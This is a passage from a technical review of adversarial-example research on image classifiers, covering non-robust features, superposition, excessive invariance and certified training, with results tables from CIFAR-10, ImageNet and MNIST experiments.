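They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts ImageNet's animal photographs into nine groups such as dogs, birds and insects. The table shows accuracy on unaltered test images.

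| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the fixed-target version, the training images labelled "deer" were all cats, with perturbations that had made a first network output "deer". A second network trained on this dataset still classified 43.7% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It could not have done so if the perturbations had worked only because of quirks in the first network, so they must contain patterns that real images of the target class also contain.

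The visible animal also reliably predicted the label during training. A network that relied on it would give every test image the next class on the list, but the new network did this for only 16.2% of them. When Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to make the perturbations, the result reversed, and the new network gave 5.8% of test images their true label and 65.5% the next class.

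The random-target result is weaker evidence than the fixed-target one. An attack aimed at "cat" may slightly strengthen a visible, robust feature of cats, and a network can learn from this small change because no other visible feature predicts the label when targets are random. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) attributed at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy to such changes. The fixed-target version avoids this problem because the robust features still indicate the original class.

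The experiment may also explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool others. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the fixed-target images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples, as one would expect if the networks share non-robust features. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports such features in medical images too.

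### A "robust" dataset

Ilyas and colleagues then tried to remove non-robust features from the training data. For each training image x, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the last layer before the logits in an adversarially trained network had nearly the same activations for it as for x. They gave the result x's label. Because the starting image was unrelated to that label, only features that the adversarially trained network uses should still predict the label. They made a control dataset in the same way with an ordinary network.

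The table shows accuracy on the normal CIFAR-10 test set, without an attack and with ℓ2 changes of up to 0.25 and 0.5.

| Training | No attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, "robust" images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

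Ordinary training on the "robust" images gave a partly robust network, so neither the network's design nor the training method is enough on its own to cause the usual degree of vulnerability. But it was still much less robust than the network that had supplied the features.

The control images tend to look like the unrelated images they started from, although their activations match those of x. They therefore resemble the metamers that Jacobsen and colleagues used as evidence of excessive invariance. A new network trained on the control images still reached 87.68% accuracy on normal images, so the matching activations must reflect patterns that are useful for classifying real images, even though people see something else in the control images.

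### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can also fool a network without using such patterns. The method attacks one network f while keeping an ensemble of ten others, f₁ to f₁₀, on the correct answer. For an image x with true label y and target t, it minimizes

L(f, x, t) + the average of L(fᵢ, x, y)

where L is the loss. With ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, the attack succeeded on f for 98.6% of images, but only 0.8% of them gave the target label on a newly trained network. For an ordinary attack, the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%.

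Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with both kinds of attack. In the table, "next class" means the new network assigned a test image to the class after its true one, as if it had learned from the visible object.

| Attack on the training images | True class | Next class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferable, ℓ∞ | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, ℓ2 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
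| Non-transferable, ℓ2 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The non-transferable images taught the new network almost nothing about the true classes. The perturbations may contain more useful information than this suggests, because the second term of the loss rewards changes that strengthen the original class, and those changes would also help the new network learn the shifted labels. Even so, f misclassified the images while the ensemble still classified them correctly. In the original experiment, networks relied more on the perturbation than on the visible object, but the ordinary ℓ∞ attack shows that they don't always do so.

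Nakkiran gave another example, where the data have no fragile direction. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values range from −1 to 1, and a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels changed its prediction on almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, so the vulnerability came from memorizing the wrong labels.

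Nakkiran also objected to the definition of a non-robust feature. For any robust feature, one can invent a second function that gives the same values on all real images but very different values on images close to them. This function counts as a useful, non-robust feature, so every dataset has such features by definition. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that their definitions allow these contrived features, but argued that they can't explain the experiment. If an attack changed only the contrived part, the real part would still indicate the original class, and a network trained on fixed targets would learn the wrong labels.

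Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied to their critics in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). They had meant to claim that some, not all, adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing other faults would not remove the vulnerability. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples did not transfer between models, and that models trained on them did not learn to classify ordinary images, which supports their link between transfer and useful features.

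Eric Wallace, another critic, suggested that the second network might be copying the first through its labels. Engstrom and colleagues answered that networks of other designs also learned from the images, so the second network could not be copying weights. If it copied the first network's features, those features still had to help classify unaltered test images. This seems right, so the fixed-target experiment remains strong evidence, although its critics correctly identified other causes.

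### Whether the patterns are useful for anything else

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, asks whether such features are real aspects of the world. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, turned a similar question into an experiment. They reasoned that a truly useful feature should help under other training methods, and tried three that don't use labels:

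- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar activations to altered copies of the same image.
- Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden parts of an image.
- Diffusion trains it to remove noise.

Li and colleagues trained networks by each of four methods, including ordinary supervised training, on "robust" and "non-robust" images made by the procedure of Ilyas and colleagues. They then fitted a linear classifier to the networks' activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy achieved with natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio among the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.645 with supervised training and 0.141 with diffusion.

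Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between training methods, even when the networks had the same design. They transferred well between different designs trained with labels. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. In the non-robust images, the visible content comes from an unrelated picture, and only a faint pattern is associated with the label. Training a model to fill in or restore pictures does little to make it represent a pattern that contributes almost nothing to them. The model's failure shows that the pattern isn't a general-purpose description of the image, but it doesn't contradict the claim by Ilyas and colleagues that the pattern predicts the label.

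A feature that predicts the label on average can still cause a network to misclassify particular images, even without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which robust networks do better than ordinary ones, and attributes the ordinary networks' mistakes to non-robust features.

### Measuring the mix

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how often ordinary attacks use predictive features. They call an adversarial example that doesn't do so an adversarial bug. To tell them apart, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and averaged the copies' outputs. They then computed

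score = JS(ensemble output for the original, ensemble output for the altered image) / typical JS for the two classes

Here JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The typical value is its average over pairs of unaltered images, one from the original class and one from the class the attack produced. A score near 1 means the ensemble's output changed about as much as it would between unaltered images of the two classes, while a score near 0 means the perturbation affected only the attacked network.

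Crawford and colleagues tested the idea by applying random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to adversarial images. They had used the same kinds of changes in training, so the network should rely on patterns that survive them. After the changes, 95.1% of ordinary adversarial images kept their target label. Only 3.9% of images made by Nakkiran's method did, and 85.7% went back to the label of the source image.

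The table gives results for CIFAR-10. The last column counts successful attacks with a score below 0.10.

| Network | ε | Robust accuracy | Low-scoring attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary | 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 16/255 | 14.2% | 24.5% |
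| Adversarially trained | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

Bugs are common among the smallest successful attacks and almost disappear among larger ones. The exact shares depend on the cut-off. At ε = 1/255, only 23.1% of successful attacks on the ordinary network scored below 0.01. The figures for large ε may also understate how often a bug would have been enough to change the label, because projected gradient descent keeps lowering the loss after the label has changed and may alter predictive features unnecessarily.

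The two weaknesses respond differently to training. Sharpness-aware minimization trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly. At ε = 3/255, it reduced the share of low-scoring attacks from 39.6% to 16.2%. But the average ℓ∞ change needed to alter predictive features stayed at 0.013, while adversarial training raised it to 0.051. A smoother loss therefore seems to protect against bugs without reducing the network's reliance on non-robust features.

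#### Why the "robust" dataset falls short

Crawford and colleagues also rebuilt the "robust" dataset, using an adversarially trained network with a robust accuracy of 61.6% at ε = 8/255. An ordinary network trained on the resulting images had a robust accuracy of only 2.0%. But this test is much harsher than the original, which used ℓ2 changes. At ε = 3/255, the ordinary network had a robust accuracy of 42.2%, compared with 83.2% for the adversarially trained one.

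Li and colleagues had found a similar gap and concluded that robust features alone can't make a network robust. At ε = 8/255, only 9.6% of successful attacks on the second network scored below 0.10, whereas most would have had low scores if bugs explained the gap. The second network had apparently gone back to using non-robust features. When Crawford and colleagues used it to make another "robust" dataset, the images resembled those made with an ordinary network.

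They argue that this happens because a dataset does not determine which features a network will use, and a network can build a robust feature out of many non-robust ones. The "robust" images therefore still contained predictive patterns that a small change could reverse. This weakens the original claim that Ilyas and colleagues had removed such patterns from the data, but not the evidence from the fixed-target experiment.

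### Features that share directions inside the network

Two papers from 2025 look for the cause in how networks store information. ResNet-18 computes logits for 1,000 ImageNet classes from a layer of only 512 values. Researchers who study the insides of networks often treat each concept that a network represents as a direction in the space of activations, and they call these directions features too. When there are more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles. This arrangement is superposition, and its cost is interference, because activating one feature also changes the reading for others:

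reading for feature j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the strength of feature i, vᵢ is its direction, and the sum covers all features other than j. Few features are active in a natural image, so the sum stays small. But if 100 features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, an attacker who changes each of their strengths by 0.1, with signs chosen so that the effects add up, can shift the reading of feature j by 1.

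Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 values and then reconstruct them. When the features were rarer in the data, the networks stored more of them in the same space and generally became easier to attack, although vulnerability dipped where pairs of features pointed in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the number of features stored per dimension.

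Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in a full-sized network, so at that scale they could test only whether robustness affects it. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a network's activations using a few active features at a time. These worked better on adversarially trained versions of ResNet18 than on the ordinary one, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less superposition. Another possible reason is that robust networks use less of the image and so have simpler activations. In the last stage of the ordinary network, projected gradient descent attacks raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351.

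Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a task with an exact oracle. Each input value counts as evidence for one class, and the true label is the class with the most evidence in total. The network has to squeeze the evidence for k classes through m values. For a linear network, the best small attack from class j to class l is proportional to

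Wᵀ(w_l − w_j)

where W is the matrix that compresses the input, and w_j and w_l are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. Attacks found by projected gradient descent matched this formula closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be the same direction). With m = k, the network stored the classes at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

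In the same task, Stevinson and colleagues could control how often attacks transferred between networks. When the inputs were independent, networks from different random starts arranged the classes differently and 5% of attacks transferred, but 98% transferred when correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement. This complicates the measure used by Crawford and colleagues, because an attack that exploits interference shared by all the copies would change the ensemble's output and so look like an attack on a predictive feature of the data.

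Results on real images were less clear. Stevinson and colleagues put a bottleneck of m values before the last layer of vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches). They then used the class directions to predict how an attack would affect each class other than the source and target, and compared these predictions with the actual effects. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with m = 2, but that network classified only 58.7% of clean images correctly. With m = 10, enough for one dimension per class, accuracy rose to 89.3% but the correlation fell to 0.16.

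A network without a bottleneck can also use few dimensions. Strengthening the penalty on large weights reduced the number of dimensions that mattered from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but they have not shown that it is necessary. It plausibly contributes to the vulnerability of ordinary image classifiers, though how much is not yet known.

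Superposition can be compatible with the relabelling result. Gorton and Lewis suggest that new networks can learn from adversarial perturbations because the perturbations activate combinations of features that are useful on real images. The two explanations still differ on what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues attribute fragility to how the pattern appears in the data, whereas Stevinson and colleagues hold that the same pattern can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which directions it shares with other features.

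### Texture, and the comparison with excessive invariance

Some predictive patterns are easy to see, but people don't rely on them as much as networks do. In a 2018 paper, Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on ImageNet rely more on texture than on shape. Training on a version of ImageNet without the texture information made networks more resistant to some kinds of image corruption.

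A network that recognized elephants only by their skin would fail in two ways. If someone gave a cat the skin of an elephant, the network would change its answer from "cat" to "elephant", although people would still see a cat. If someone changed an elephant's shape into a cat's but kept the skin, the network would wrongly keep answering "elephant". Reliance on one predictive pattern can therefore cause either excessive sensitivity or excessive invariance, as with Jia and Liang's distractors.

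Ilyas and colleagues focus on the fragile patterns that networks use, while Jacobsen and colleagues focus on the evidence that networks ignore, and the two accounts suggest different remedies. If the main fault is the use of fragile patterns, removing them from the data should help, as the "robust" dataset partly did. If the main fault is that cross-entropy does not train a network to use further evidence, a different loss should help even with the fragile patterns still present. The gains from spectral decoupling, if they are real, fit that second prediction.

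The fixed-target images provide a partial test, because both the visible object and the perturbation predict the label in training. A network that used only one of them would give nearly all test images either the true class or the next one. In the original experiment, 43.7% of test images got the true class and 16.2% got the next one. In Nakkiran's version with ℓ∞ changes, the shares were 23.7% and 40.4%. The networks seem to have learned something from both, a less extreme result than the neglect Shah and colleagues found with planted features.

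The two accounts differ most over adversarial training. If the problem is that networks use fragile patterns, a network that stops using them should agree with people more often. But adversarial training may not help a network that neglects evidence, and in Shah and colleagues' experiments the neglect remained. It may even make matters worse by pushing the network towards overly robust features, which stay the same under changes large enough to alter the true label.

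## 2019–2020: how robustness inside a norm ball makes classifiers too invariant

Adversarial training teaches a network to give every image in the norm ball around a training image the same label as that training image. If one of those images has a different true label, the network learns to misclassify it. In their 2019 workshop paper, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen and colleagues argued that this happens on MNIST. A year later, Tramèr and colleagues added a general argument and tested more networks.

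### Robustness from ignoring the input

The simplest robust classifier outputs "3" for every input. No attack can change its answer, so it has no sensitivity examples. But the pre-image of "3" contains every possible image, so any legible 5 is an invariance example for any 3. Ordinary testing reveals the problem, because the classifier gets only about 10% of MNIST digits right. Jacobsen and colleagues concluded that the familiar trade-off between accuracy and robustness leaves out a third quantity, invariance.

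Sensitivity and invariance can also vary independently. Suppose a linear classifier maps an input (x₁, x₂) to the outputs (10x₁, 0.1x₂). The factors 10 and 0.1 are the map's singular values, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. The largest determines sensitivity, since a change of only 0.1 in x₁ shifts an output by 1. The smallest determines invariance, since the same shift requires a change of 10 in x₂. If it were zero, no change in x₂ would affect the outputs. Reducing the 10 to 1 makes the classifier less sensitive to x₁ but no more responsive to x₂.

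A more realistic example is an MNIST classifier that rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before passing the image to a network. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so rounding hardly affects accuracy. It also erases most changes smaller than 0.5, which makes the classifier very robust by the ℓ∞ measure. But an attacker can draw grey strokes with a value of 0.45 on the black background. People see the strokes, while the network receives the same rounded image. Jacobsen and colleagues show a 1 and a 4 that become identical after rounding.

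### Two attacks on the spheres

Jacobsen and colleagues also returned to the two concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, with radii 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. Their classifier measures the length of a point using only 490 of its coordinates and answers "outer" if this length is above a threshold of about 1.1. It classifies nearly all random test points correctly. They attacked it in two ways, each time ending on one of the spheres so that the true label was certain:

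- **Sensitivity attack, starting on the outer sphere.** Shrink the 490 coordinates until their length falls below the threshold, then stretch the ten ignored ones until the point is back on the outer sphere. The true label is still "outer", but the prediction changes to "inner".
- **Invariance attack, starting on the inner sphere.** Leave the 490 coordinates alone and stretch the ten ignored ones until the point reaches the outer sphere. The true label changes to "outer", but the prediction is still "inner".

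For a typical point, the sensitivity attack covers a distance of about 0.5 and the invariance attack about 0.7. The sensitivity attack fails on the inner sphere because the 490 coordinates can never have a length above 1 there, so no movement along that sphere changes the prediction. The invariance attack fails from a typical point on the outer sphere because those coordinates alone have a length of about 1.29, which is too long to fit on the inner sphere.

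Testing only for sensitivity would therefore make the classifier look flawless on the inner sphere. Jacobsen and colleagues concluded that a full account of a model's failures needs both attacks. However, both attacks end at a point on the outer sphere that has too little of its length in the 490 coordinates. The classifier has a single fault, and the attack's starting point determines which type of adversarial example results.

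### Why no radius prevents both errors

Tramèr and colleagues explained the conflict by comparing distances with true labels. A distance is aligned with the oracle if, for every input x, all inputs with the same true label as x are closer to x than any input with a different label. Otherwise there is distance-oracle misalignment. The usual norms are misaligned for photographs. In one of Jacobsen and colleagues' examples, a photograph was closer in ℓ2 distance to a copy with its tennis ball replaced by a strawberry (23.2) than to a copy with a barely visible perturbation (24.3).

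For an input x with true label y, the smallest change that produces a different valid label has the size

ε*(x) = min{ ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) ∉ {y, ⊥} }

Let x₂ be the nearest input with a different label, at distance ε*(x). If the distance is misaligned at x, there is also an input x₁ that has the same label as x but is at least as far away as x₂. Suppose that someone trains a network to be robust within radius ε of x:

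- If ε is smaller than ε*(x), the ball contains neither x₁ nor x₂. The training requires nothing of the network at x₁, so x₁ may be a sensitivity example.
- If ε is larger than ε*(x), the ball contains x₂. A network that is robust throughout the ball must give x₂ the label y, so x₂ is an invariance example.

No choice of ε rules out both excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance. A radius that is too small allows a classifier to be too sensitive, but one that is too large forces it to be too invariant. Using a different radius for each image could avoid the forced errors but would still allow the others. A single radius for a whole dataset is even harder to choose, because Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier than others to turn into each other.

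The trade-off comes from using norm-ball robustness as the goal. A classifier that always agreed with the oracle would make neither error, but it would fail a robustness test with too large a radius, because it would correctly change its answer at x₂.

Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding an aligned distance, the obvious remedy, is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Given an aligned distance, a classifier needs only one labelled example of each class, or ten images for MNIST. Any new digit is closer to the example of its own class than to the other nine, so the nearest example always gives the correct label. Conversely, a perfect classifier provides an aligned distance, which is 0 between inputs with the same label and 1 between inputs with different labels. The proof doesn't rule out distances that are imperfect but better than the usual norms.

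### Turning one digit into another

To find out how often MNIST balls contain a different digit, Tramèr and colleagues wrote a program that changes a digit's true label with as small a change as possible. The version for ℓ0, which changes few pixels, works as follows:

1. Take a test image, such as an 8, and all training images with other labels, leaving out the 20% that are least typical.
2. Rotate these by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to 6 pixels, slant them by up to 20% and resize them by up to 50%. Choose the result that is closest to the 8, which might be a 3.
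3. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than 0.5, and group them into clusters.
4. Apply every combination of clusters to the 8. With three clusters, this gives eight candidates.
5. Use an image-generating network to judge how plausible each candidate is as a digit of the new class, and keep the best.

The last three steps matter because many differences between an 8 and a 3, such as a slightly longer stroke at the bottom, don't help to turn one into the other. Choosing among the clusters halved the number of changed pixels on average. Successful images differed from the originals in a mean of 25.9 of their 784 pixels.

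The simpler ℓ∞ version finds a similar digit from a class chosen to look convincing, such as a 7 or a 4 for an original 1, and moves every pixel towards it by at most 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 random test images by hand in an image editor that enforced the same limits.

None of these methods uses a classifier, so the researchers could test every network on the same images and needed people to label them only once. They asked 40 people to label 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. Everyone agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered test images, and over 90% agreed on the other two. An altered image counted as a success if at least 70% of the people gave it the same new label.

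| Change to the image | Label changed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| ℓ0, by program | 55% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.3, by program | 21% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.4, by program | 37% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The program missed many possible changes. At a radius of 0.4, a person succeeded more than twice as often as the program, so its figures are best read as lower limits on how many balls contain an image of another digit.

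Out of 100 ℓ0 images, Tramèr and colleagues report 55 with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without agreement, which adds up to 107. The workshop paper gives 48 instead of 55 in its text, which brings the total to 100, and it gives 14 instead of 21 for ℓ∞ changes of 0.3. The higher figures probably include images for which the new label was the most common answer but fell short of 70%. The difference matters little to the argument, but it means that people were less sure of some new labels than the 70% rule suggests.

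### Agreement between networks and people

Tramèr and colleagues then tested six networks on the images whose labels had changed. All six gave the right label to 99% of unaltered digits. Besides an undefended ResNet-18 and two adversarially trained networks, they included three other defences:

- ℓ0 Sparse uses a Fourier transform to remove the effect of changes to a few pixels.
- ABS, short for "analysis by synthesis", has a separate model of each digit and chooses the one that best reproduces the image.
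- Binary-ABS does the same after rounding the pixels to 0 or 1.

The table shows how often each network gave the same label as people. A dagger marks changes outside the norm ball within which the defence claims robustness.

| Network | ℓ0 | ℓ∞, 0.3 | ℓ∞, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ℓ0 Sparse | 38% | 19%† | 27%† |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
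| Adversarial training, ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | 56%† | 0% | 16%† |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2, ε = 2 | 27%† | 5%† | 19%† |

Every defended network agreed with people less often than the undefended one on all three kinds of image. Robust accuracy, the usual measure, can be very misleading. Binary-ABS has a robust accuracy of 60% against ordinary ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.4, but when digits were changed within the same limit so that people gave them a new label, it matched that label only 8% of the time. Images changed within a limit of 0.3 are harder than those with a limit of 0.4 because a smaller change that still alters the true label is less likely to alter the network's answer.

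These percentages come from few images. With success rates of 21% and 37%, the ℓ∞ columns are based on about 21 and 37 images, so one image in the middle column changes the result by almost five percentage points. The undefended network's 33% in that column is about seven images.

The choice of undefended network also matters. In the workshop paper, the undefended baseline agreed with people on 54% of the ℓ0 images, slightly less than ABS (58%) and the ℓ∞-trained network (56%). It agreed with people on none of the ℓ∞ images, so no defence could do worse there. The later paper's clear ranking therefore depends partly on its use of a ResNet-18 as the undefended network, although ℓ0 Sparse and the ℓ2-trained network did worse than the baseline on ℓ0 images in both papers.

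#### Training with larger and larger balls

Tramèr and colleagues made a more convincing comparison by training networks that differed only in their ℓ∞ training radius, which ranged from 0 to 0.4. As the radius grew, the networks agreed with people less often on the ℓ∞ invariance images. Networks trained with a related norm, ℓ1, showed the same pattern on the ℓ0 images. Even networks trained with ℓ∞ radii below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

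The excessive invariance also extended to larger perturbations than the robustness did. A network trained with a radius of 0.2 had a robust accuracy of only 6% against ordinary attacks of size 0.3, yet on invariance images of size 0.3 and above, it wrongly kept the original label more often than an undefended network did. Both results are possible because an ordinary attack needs only one direction in which the network is weak, while an invariance image lies in a particular direction, towards another digit. The network can be too insensitive to changes in that direction and still be fragile in others.

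Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) repeated the basic comparison with their own network in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*. On 100 hand-made images from Tramèr and colleagues, the network's labels matched people's 80.0% of the time after ordinary training and 57.9% after adversarial training with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3.

### A proof that guarantees errors

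Adversarial training might be at fault, since it tests only the changes its attack finds. Tramèr and colleagues therefore also examined a network whose robustness is proven. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) had trained it with a method called CROWN-IBP in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*.

CROWN-IBP builds on interval bound propagation, which replaces each pixel value with the range it could take after an attack and calculates the resulting range for every unit in the network. If a unit computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.1 and 0.9 and b between 0 and 0.4, its value lies between −0.2 and 1.8. An image is certified if the ranges in the last layer guarantee that the original class keeps the largest logit. These ranges are often much wider than necessary, so CROWN-IBP combines them during training with tighter limits from another method. On MNIST,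 Zhang and colleagues could not certify 7.02% of test images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, and 12.06% at 0.4.

Tramèr and colleagues tested the network with a radius of 0.4, which has certificates for 87% of test images. The network gave the original label to 96% of the 100 images that their program had made with that limit, including the failed ones, so its accuracy by the usual definition was 96%. But it agreed with the people's labels on only 63% of these images (the paper's introduction gives 60%) and on 12% of the 50 hand-made images.

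The constant classifier's strategy would score almost the same as these last figures. People gave 37% of the program's images and 88% of the hand-made ones a different label from the original, so a classifier that always repeated the original label would agree with them on 63% and 12%. The network's score fell because it kept giving the original labels after the true ones had changed.

The proof is correct, but it guarantees a mistake whenever a different digit lies within the certified radius. If the 50 hand-made images are typical, 88% of test images have a different digit within 0.4. Since 87% of test images have certificates, at least 75% must have both, and near each of these is a legible digit that the network provably misclassifies. At a radius of 0.3, where hand-made changes altered 26% of labels and about 93% of images are certified, the same calculation gives at least 19%.

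Researchers have continued to compete on this measure. *CTBENCH* (2024) reports that recent methods certify more than 93% of MNIST images at a radius of 0.3. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) still tests on MNIST. It found that progress had stalled at larger radii and recommends more work on them. The larger radius it uses for CIFAR-10 is only the usual 8/255, but on MNIST a higher certified score at 0.3 would require the network to be wrong about more digits.

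### Overly robust features

The adversarially trained and certified networks do well on an ordinary test even though they are wrong about so many legible digits. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with overly robust features, which are patterns that predict the label in the dataset and remain unchanged by changes large enough to alter the true label. They are the counterpart of the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues, which also predict the label but can be reversed by a tiny change.

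One such feature in MNIST is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. An 8 contains a lot of ink, so this number helps to distinguish 8s from other digits. Because most pixels are close to 0 or 1, a change of 0.4 rarely moves a pixel across 0.5. But the amount of ink doesn't determine whether a digit is an 8, since an 8 can be drawn with thin strokes.

#### A worked example

Tramèr and colleagues also constructed a small artificial task. The true label is +1 or −1, and each input has these features:

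- x₁ is 0.5 if the label is +1 and −0.5 if it is −1. The oracle uses only the sign of x₁.
- x₂ is 1 or −1. Among all possible inputs, its sign is nearly unrelated to the label and matches it 50.5% of the time, for instance.
- The remaining d features are noisy, and each has an average of only 1/√d in the direction of the label.

A dataset contains a cleaned-up selection of inputs, such as the centred, upright digits in MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues represent this by making x₂ match the label much more often in the dataset, say 99% of the time, and by reducing the noise in the other features.

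A classifier that outputs the sign of x₂ is about 99% accurate on the dataset, apart from a few wrongly recorded labels. An attacker who may change each feature by up to 0.99 can move x₂ from 1 to 0.01 but can't make it negative, so the robust accuracy is also about 99%.

If an input has x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1, lowering x₁ by 0.6, to −0.1, flips the true label from +1 to −1, but the classifier still outputs +1 because x₂ is still 1. This change is within the limit of 0.99, and the same attack works on every input the classifier gets right. Its agreement with the oracle under attack is therefore 0%, although its robust accuracy is 99%.

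In this task, x₁ gives the true label exactly and the errors in the recorded labels are random, so the d weak features add no information. The most accurate classifier therefore uses x₁ alone and withstands any change smaller than 0.5. Tramèr and colleagues also use the task to explain why the most accurate classifier has sensitivity examples, but their proof assumes that it uses the weak features, which an attacker can reverse with changes of about 1/√d, or 0.01 if d is 10,000. Their explanation works only if x₁ is hard to learn, a possibility they mention only in a footnote. Their result about x₂ doesn't depend on this.

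#### Why the test set does not reveal the problem

A network can score perfectly at radius ε only if the balls around images of different classes don't overlap, since it would have to give two labels to any image in the overlap. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distances between images in several datasets. In the MNIST training set, the two closest images with different labels are 0.737 apart in ℓ∞. Balls of radius 0.3 around differently labelled images therefore never overlap, and balls of radius 0.4 overlap only for unusually close pairs.

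*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) reached a similar conclusion by calculating the best robust accuracy that any classifier could have on the images in a dataset. For MNIST, ℓ∞ attacks barely limit this accuracy until the radius reaches 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey and no classifier can do better than guessing.

Yang and colleagues also proved that when classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be both accurate and robust to changes of size r. Their classifier assigns an input to the class with the nearest member. A change of size r moves an input at most r further from its own class and at most r closer to another, so it cannot make the other class nearer. They concluded that robustness and accuracy do not inherently conflict, and that robust networks are less accurate because of current training methods.

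This doesn't contradict Tramèr and colleagues, because Yang and colleagues count the original label as correct throughout the ball. The gap between MNIST's classes contains no MNIST images, but it contains legible digits, some of them much closer to a training image of the wrong class than to any of the right one. A classifier can divide the gap in whatever way gives the best robust accuracy, and the test set won't reveal that it mislabels some of these digits. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinitely large MNIST, collected and cleaned in the same way, might not include their invariance examples.

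### What retraining repaired

If overly robust features predict the label only because the data lack variety, adding variety should help. In the artificial task, replacing x₂ and the weak features with random values during training would leave x₁ as the only useful feature. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against an attacker who slightly rotates and shifts the digit, then changes its pixels by up to ε.

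As expected, high robust accuracy became harder to reach as ε grew. This is a good sign, because some of the attacker's images deserve a new label. On invariance images with a limit of 0.4, the networks trained with rotations and shifts agreed with people more often than networks trained without them. But the augmented networks trained with a large ε still did worse than an undefended network, so data augmentation reduced the excessive invariance without removing it.

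Rauter and colleagues tried a more direct remedy, training on invariance examples. They generated 500 of them with Tramèr and colleagues' program and had ten people label them. The table shows the results on unaltered digits, on ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.3 and on the hand-made invariance images.

| Training | Unaltered | Sensitivity attack | Invariance images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
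| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Ordinary, then invariance examples | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| Adversarial, then invariance examples | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds of example at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

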